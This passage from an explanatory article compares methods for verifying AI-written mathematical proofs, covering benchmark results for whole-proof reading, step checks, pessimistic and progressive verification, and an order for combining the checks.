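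Experts also miss local slips, even after several rounds of review. Nie and colleagues went over the *Hard2Verify* labels again and changed five of the 42 "correct" solutions to "incorrect", which a human expert confirmed. One of the five is about a large rectangle divided into smaller ones, no three of which share a corner. Its first step claims that every cut runs all the way across the large rectangle. To see that this is false, put one wide rectangle on top of two squares. The cut between the squares stops halfway up, and no three of the rectangles share a corner. The rest of the proof depends on the false claim. (Another of the five has a non-local defect, since it leaves out the half of the proof that establishes an upper bound.)

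### How many flawed proofs get through

In July 2026, the researchers behind *AdvancedMathBench* published a broad test of whole-solution checking. Models read 888 AI-written proofs in advanced mathematics, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of experts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct proofs that a verifier accepts. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of flawed proofs that it rejects. Balanced F1 combines the two:

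balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, because its TNR is 0. The researchers also used a stricter score, under which a verifier gets credit for a rejection only if another model judges that the verifier's reasons agree well enough with the experts' analysis.

| Model | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | TNR with the right reasons | Balanced F1 with the right reasons |
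|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 79% | 73% | 76 | 55% | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78% | 71% | 74 | 56% | 65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 49% | 64 | 39% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 38% | 54 | 35% | 51 |

Even GPT-5.5, which scored highest on verdicts alone, accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs. When it rejected one, it often objected to the wrong thing. This hardly matters for filtering out bad proofs, but it matters a lot to someone who has to repair them. The test is harder than everyday use because the researchers left out proofs that were trivial to judge and kept ones on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed. Some of the models tested now have stronger successors.

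GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. The researchers attributed 74 of these to reasoning errors and 25 to structural ones, such as an incomplete argument or a wrong reference to an earlier step. They conclude that verifiers struggle with failures that need "global scrutiny", but the counts don't establish this. The "reasoning" category includes circular arguments, miscalculations and unjustified leaps, so it mixes global errors with local ones. The breakdown also omits how many errors of each kind GPT-5.5 caught.

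The model also rejected 95 correct proofs, and in 94 cases it was too strict, for example about an omission that is conventional in the field.

A model that can write a complete proof won't necessarily notice an incomplete one. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, only 2 of its 94 failures were structural, yet it overlooked 25 structural failures in other proofs. On problems that appeared in both tests, models that were better at writing proofs also tended to reject a larger share of flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78). Writing skill had little relation to balanced F1 (0.21), partly because GPT-5.5, the best writer, also rejected many correct proofs.

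### When rereading does not help

Some errors go undetected even after repeated readings. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs that a much weaker model wrote for two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving it a reference solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this.

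A system that writes, grades and revises a proof in a loop can get stuck on such an error. The solver revises until the grader accepts an argument with a basic mistake, which the grader misses every time. Researchers call this a "cognitive well". Lin and colleagues describe a system called Momus that tries to escape by extracting the key claims from a stalled proof and giving them to copies of the solver that haven't seen the argument. These copies try to prove each claim and also its negation. Lin and colleagues don't give figures for how well this works.

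The faulty proof that √4 is irrational shows why a fresh context could help. The step "4 divides p², so 4 divides p" is easy to miss because it copies a step from a famous argument and appears exactly where a reader expects it. Someone asked only "if 4 divides p², must 4 divide p?" can find a counterexample by trying the first even number, p = 2.

A claim extracted for testing in isolation has to be a sequent, meaning the statement together with the hypotheses it depends on. A fresh solver that received only "p² = 2q²" from the correct proof that √2 is irrational would refute it, although the line follows from the proof's supposition that √2 = p/q.

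### Whole proof first, then halves

Taking a majority vote among several readings is a poor way to catch an error that most readings miss. If a model detects a certain error in 30% of its readings, independently each time, a majority of five readings will reject the proof only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single reading. Rejecting the proof after any one objection catches the error 83% of the time, but it also rejects more correct proofs. If each reading wrongly rejects a correct proof 5% of the time, at least one of the five will do so 23% of the time.

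Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, call a rule "pessimistic" if one objection is enough to reject a proof. Their simplest version reads the whole proof several times. It caught steadily more errors in a set of competition proofs as the number of readings increased, while majority voting hardly changed. A second version divides the proof into short chunks and checks each closely, which finds subtler errors but wastes effort on proofs with an obvious one.

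The progressive version combines the two:

1. The model reads the whole proof.
2. If it finds no error, it examines each half separately.
3. If it still finds none, it examines each quarter, and so on, down to a minimum length.

Checking stops at the first round with an error, and the proof fails. With n rounds there are at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks, so three rounds need up to seven.

Huang and colleagues tested three rounds with GPT-5-mini on 1,000 expert-graded solutions to IMO-level problems. Only solutions with full marks counted as correct.

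| Method | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole proof | 92% | about 66% | 77 |
| Progressive, up to seven checks | 85% | 82% | 83 |

(The 66% comes from solving the balanced F1 formula for TNR.) The progressive method catches about 16 more of every 100 flawed proofs, but it also rejects about 7 more of every 100 correct ones.

Some of those extra rejections may be right. Huang and colleagues went through a sample of proofs that the experts had marked correct and the method had rejected:

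| Model | Rejections reviewed | Real critical error | Minor error | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, 27 of the 50 rejections pointed to a critical error that the graders had missed. The five relabelled solutions in *Hard2Verify* make this more believable. But Huang and colleagues reviewed only the rejections and mostly left aside the flawed proofs that their method had accepted, so the review can only improve the method's score. For the small Qwen model, nearly all the rejections were wrong.

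They also let Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 IMO until the verifier accepted them. By their own grading, the model earned 13 of 42 points without verification, 17 with twelve readings of the whole proof in each round, and 22 with the progressive method, which used about a quarter fewer tokens than the repeated readings. Six problems are too few for a firm conclusion, and on Problem 5 both verified versions scored lower than the unverified one.

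The pessimistic rule had a similar effect in *AdvancedMathBench*, where the researchers trained their own verifier and required eight readings to agree before it accepted a proof. On 94 held-out proofs, the rule raised TNR from 77% to 85% and lowered TPR from 81% to 79%.

### Confirming an objection before rejecting

If one objection is enough to reject a proof, a single false objection will reject a correct one. Nie and colleagues tried the strictest rule, which rejects a solution if any one of 16 readings of the whole solution objects to it. On two of their three test sets, this rule rejected more than 10% of the correct solutions with each of two models.

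Their own method, OSVerify, separates finding a possible error from deciding whether it is real. One model call divides the solution in two, and usually each half in two again. Further calls check the whole solution, each half and each quarter for errors, always with the complete solution in view. A validator then receives the problem, the complete solution and one proposed error, and judges 16 times whether that error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution fails if any one error is judged serious in enough of its 16 verdicts.

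The table shows the share of flawed solutions that gpt-oss-120b, an older open-weight model from OpenAI, rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the correct ones. "Voting" means the model read the whole solution 16 times, with the best threshold for the number of objections needed to reject it.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38% | 70% |
| *Hard2Verify* | 69% | 85% |
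| First Proof research problems | 36% | 58% |

Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used for the test, which makes both methods look better than they are. But they also set a threshold on other Putnam solutions and applied it to the test set. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 flawed solutions and 2 of 50 correct ones. Voting, with a threshold set in the same way, rejected no solutions, flawed or correct.

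Splitting helped mainly up to quarters. Beyond that, the gains were small.

The validator also improved the module-by-module checks of Barkallah and colleagues. On *Hard2Verify*, with the same 5% limit, it raised the share of flawed solutions that these checks rejected from 90% to 94%. With no false rejections allowed, the share rose from zero to 93%. A plausible explanation is that checking individual modules helps find errors, but judging whether an objection matters requires reading the complete solution.

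### Section reviews and a global verifier

Stellar Colosseum, the Google Research system of Lin and colleagues, combines local and global reading while it writes a proof. It first looks for a strategy, then divides the planned proof into sections and records which sections each one may rely on. A local reviewer checks each finished section against its assigned task and the sections it uses, then marks it ready, conditional or rejected. "Ready" means that later sections may rely on its result, and a section with an open gap can't be ready. If the review finds an unresolved defect, the system rewrites that section and leaves the unaffected ones alone.

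When all the sections are in place, a global verifier reads the original problem, the complete document and short records of the local reviews. Its instructions include the warning "A ready local verdict is not itself a proof." It must read to the end even if it finds a fatal gap early. The local records show which claims a reviewer attacked or left conditional, and the verifier checks that the document doesn't treat any of them as established elsewhere.

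Several model calls independently review the whole proof, and other calls merge the reviews. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, no matter how many reviews accepted it.

The final review links every defect to a section, or to both sections if the fault lies between two. For the bounded sequence in the first table, it would list section 2, which proved the result only if Lemma A holds, and section 4, which dropped that condition. The repair might be to prove Lemma A or to carry the condition into section 4, and a writer who saw only one section couldn't choose between these repairs. After the repair, the global verifier reads the entire proof again. If the defects undermine the whole strategy, the system returns to searching for a new one.

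Lin and colleagues report no run without the global verifier, so they did not measure how much it contributes. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from computer science papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30% alone and 54% inside Colosseum. That gain comes from the whole system, including the search for strategies and the many parallel attempts.

Another result from the same benchmark comes closer to measuring a reading of the whole proof. Lin and colleagues ran Colosseum once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash, then chose one of the two proofs for each theorem. When they relied on the first run's own verifier, 65% of the chosen proofs were correct. When they instead had Gemini 3.7 Flash read the first proof eight times and went with a majority of at least five, 71% were correct. An automated grader with access to a reference proof scored all of the proofs. A reader from outside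 the run therefore seems to have caught failures that the run's own verifier missed.

### Whether the two kinds of check miss different errors

Reading the whole solution in addition to checking its steps is useful only if it catches something the step checks miss. Saldivar and Slivinski compared Theoria, whose judges examine one change at a time, with two judges that read whole solutions, Claude Opus and OpenAI's Codex. On 185 exam questions, each method approved 105 answers.

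| Pair | Wrong answers that both approved | Wrong answers that at least one approved | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoria and Opus | 2 | 14 | 0.14 |
| Theoria and Codex | 4 | 11 | 0.36 |
| Opus and Codex | 4 | 11 | 0.36 |

The overlap is the second column divided by the third. It is better to compare it with the overlap of two methods whose mistakes are unrelated than with 1, the score for identical mistakes. Saldivar and Slivinski compare it with 1 and consider it low. The model that answered the questions got 30 of them wrong, and by this count Theoria and Opus each approved 8 of the 30. If they had picked those 8 at random, they would have shared about 2 (8 × 8/30), which is how many they did share. The other two pairs shared twice as many as expected from random picks, though with such small numbers this could be luck.

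The two judges of whole solutions also overlapped with each other no more than Codex did with Theoria. The difference is therefore hard to attribute to Theoria's format, since using a different model may work just as well.

| Rule for approving an answer | Approved | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Theoria alone | 105 | 96 (91%) |
| Opus alone | 105 | 97 (92%) |
| Codex alone | 105 | 98 (93%) |
| Theoria and Opus both approve | 77 | 74 (96%) |
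| Theoria and Codex both approve | 86 | 82 (95%) |
| At least two of the three approve | 109 | 102 (94%) |
| All three approve | 67 | 65 (97%) |

Requiring Opus to agree with Theoria reduced the number of wrong answers approved from 9 to 3, but 22 fewer correct answers were approved. The two-out-of-three rule slightly improved both counts. All three methods approved the same two wrong answers, although Saldivar and Slivinski write at one point that "no problem defeats both" members of a pair.

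These are answers to exam questions, not proofs, and Theoria's judges can see the full argument, so the results only suggest what would happen if each step were checked entirely on its own.

How the verdicts are combined also matters. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, averaging scores from different judges was generally no better for picking the best proof than using the best single judge. In an average, three confident approvals can outweigh one correct objection.

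### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured all of them on one set of proofs. Suppose that out of 100 flawed proofs, 70 have a local error and 30 have only non-local ones, such as a missing case. Step checks catch 90% of the local errors and none of the others. A whole reading catches 60% of either kind. A structural check catches 80% of the non-local errors. If the checks miss errors independently, this many flawed proofs get through:

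| Checks | Local errors missed | Non-local errors missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| Whole reading | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Steps and whole reading | 2.8 | 12 | 14.8 |
| Steps, structure and whole reading | 2.8 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

The two checks are mediocre separately but fairly good together here, because each catches some of the errors the other misses. Most of the remaining misses are non-local, so better step checks would help very little. Even perfect ones would only reduce the total from 14.8 to 12.

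False alarms also become more likely as proofs get longer. If a step check wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps, it rejects about 18% of correct 20-step proofs (1 − 0.99²⁰). The step-by-step judge in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* had this problem. It checked one highlighted step at a time and accepted a proof only if every step passed. Its approvals were more reliable than those of a judge that assessed the whole proof at once, but it rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy was lower.

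Nie and colleagues have a formula for what this means for an expert who reads every proof that passes. If p is the share of proofs that are correct, the number the expert reads for each correct one is:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR)

Suppose one proof in ten is correct, and only the step checks raise false alarms. With step checks alone, the expert reads about 5.1 proofs for each correct one. Adding a reading of the whole solution lowers this to 2.6, and adding the structural check lowers it to 1.6.

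These figures assume that the misses are independent, which is optimistic because an error that is hard for one verifier to find is often hard for another. In the worst case, reading the whole solution misses every error that both the step checks and the structural check miss. The step checks and the whole reading together then miss 7 local and 12 non-local errors, a total of 19 instead of 14.8. With the structural check added, the total is 7 + 6 = 13 instead of 5.2. The three checks together still miss fewer errors than any one alone, but they let through two and a half times as many flawed proofs as they would if the misses were independent.

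This does the most harm when the same check is repeated. If a whole reading catches 60% of flawed proofs and each repetition is independent, three readings together miss only about 6%. But suppose the model never notices the error in 30% of the proofs, and each reading independently catches six out of seven of the rest. A single reading still catches 60%, but three or even thirty readings miss about 30%.

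Real models seem closer to this second case. When Nie and colleagues increased the number of whole readings of the Putnam solutions from 16 to 64, with the same 5% limit, gpt-oss-120b rejected 40% of the flawed solutions, compared with 41% before. In a paper on a number theory conjecture about the Manin constant, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. A second check is therefore more useful if it differs from the first, for example by using another model, testing one claim in a fresh context, or leaving the bookkeeping to a program.

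### An order for the checks

The following order puts cheap checks early and gives each later one the information it needs:

1. **Target and hypotheses.** Compare the last statement of the proof, together with any hypotheses still open, with the original problem. A proof that 8 divides n² − 1 "for odd n" fails here if the problem says "for every integer n", and nobody has to read the algebra.
2. **Structure.** Record what each step cites, where each hypothesis opens and closes, and which cases the proof covers. Look for circular citations, results that leak out of a finished case, and conditions that disappear. As in GDV's structural pass, a program can do most of this once someone has identified the links.
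3. **Steps with context.** Check each inference with its premises and all its open hypotheses, which the second check has just collected. If a verifier objects, confirm the objection against the complete proof before rejecting anything.
4. **Whole reading.** Give a different model or a person the problem, the complete proof and the list of claims that earlier checks questioned. Ask about shifting definitions, missing cases, dropped conditions and the target, and don't let the earlier approvals count as evidence.

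If most of the proofs are bad, it also makes sense to start with one quick reading of each whole proof, as Huang and colleagues do, to remove the obvious failures before running the checks that need more compute. This doesn't replace the final reading, which can use the results of the other checks.

Repairing a proof can invalidate an earlier check. If the writer fixes a faulty lemma by adding "n is odd" to its hypotheses, the lemma may now be correct while the theorem no longer covers every integer, so the checks have to start again with the target statement.
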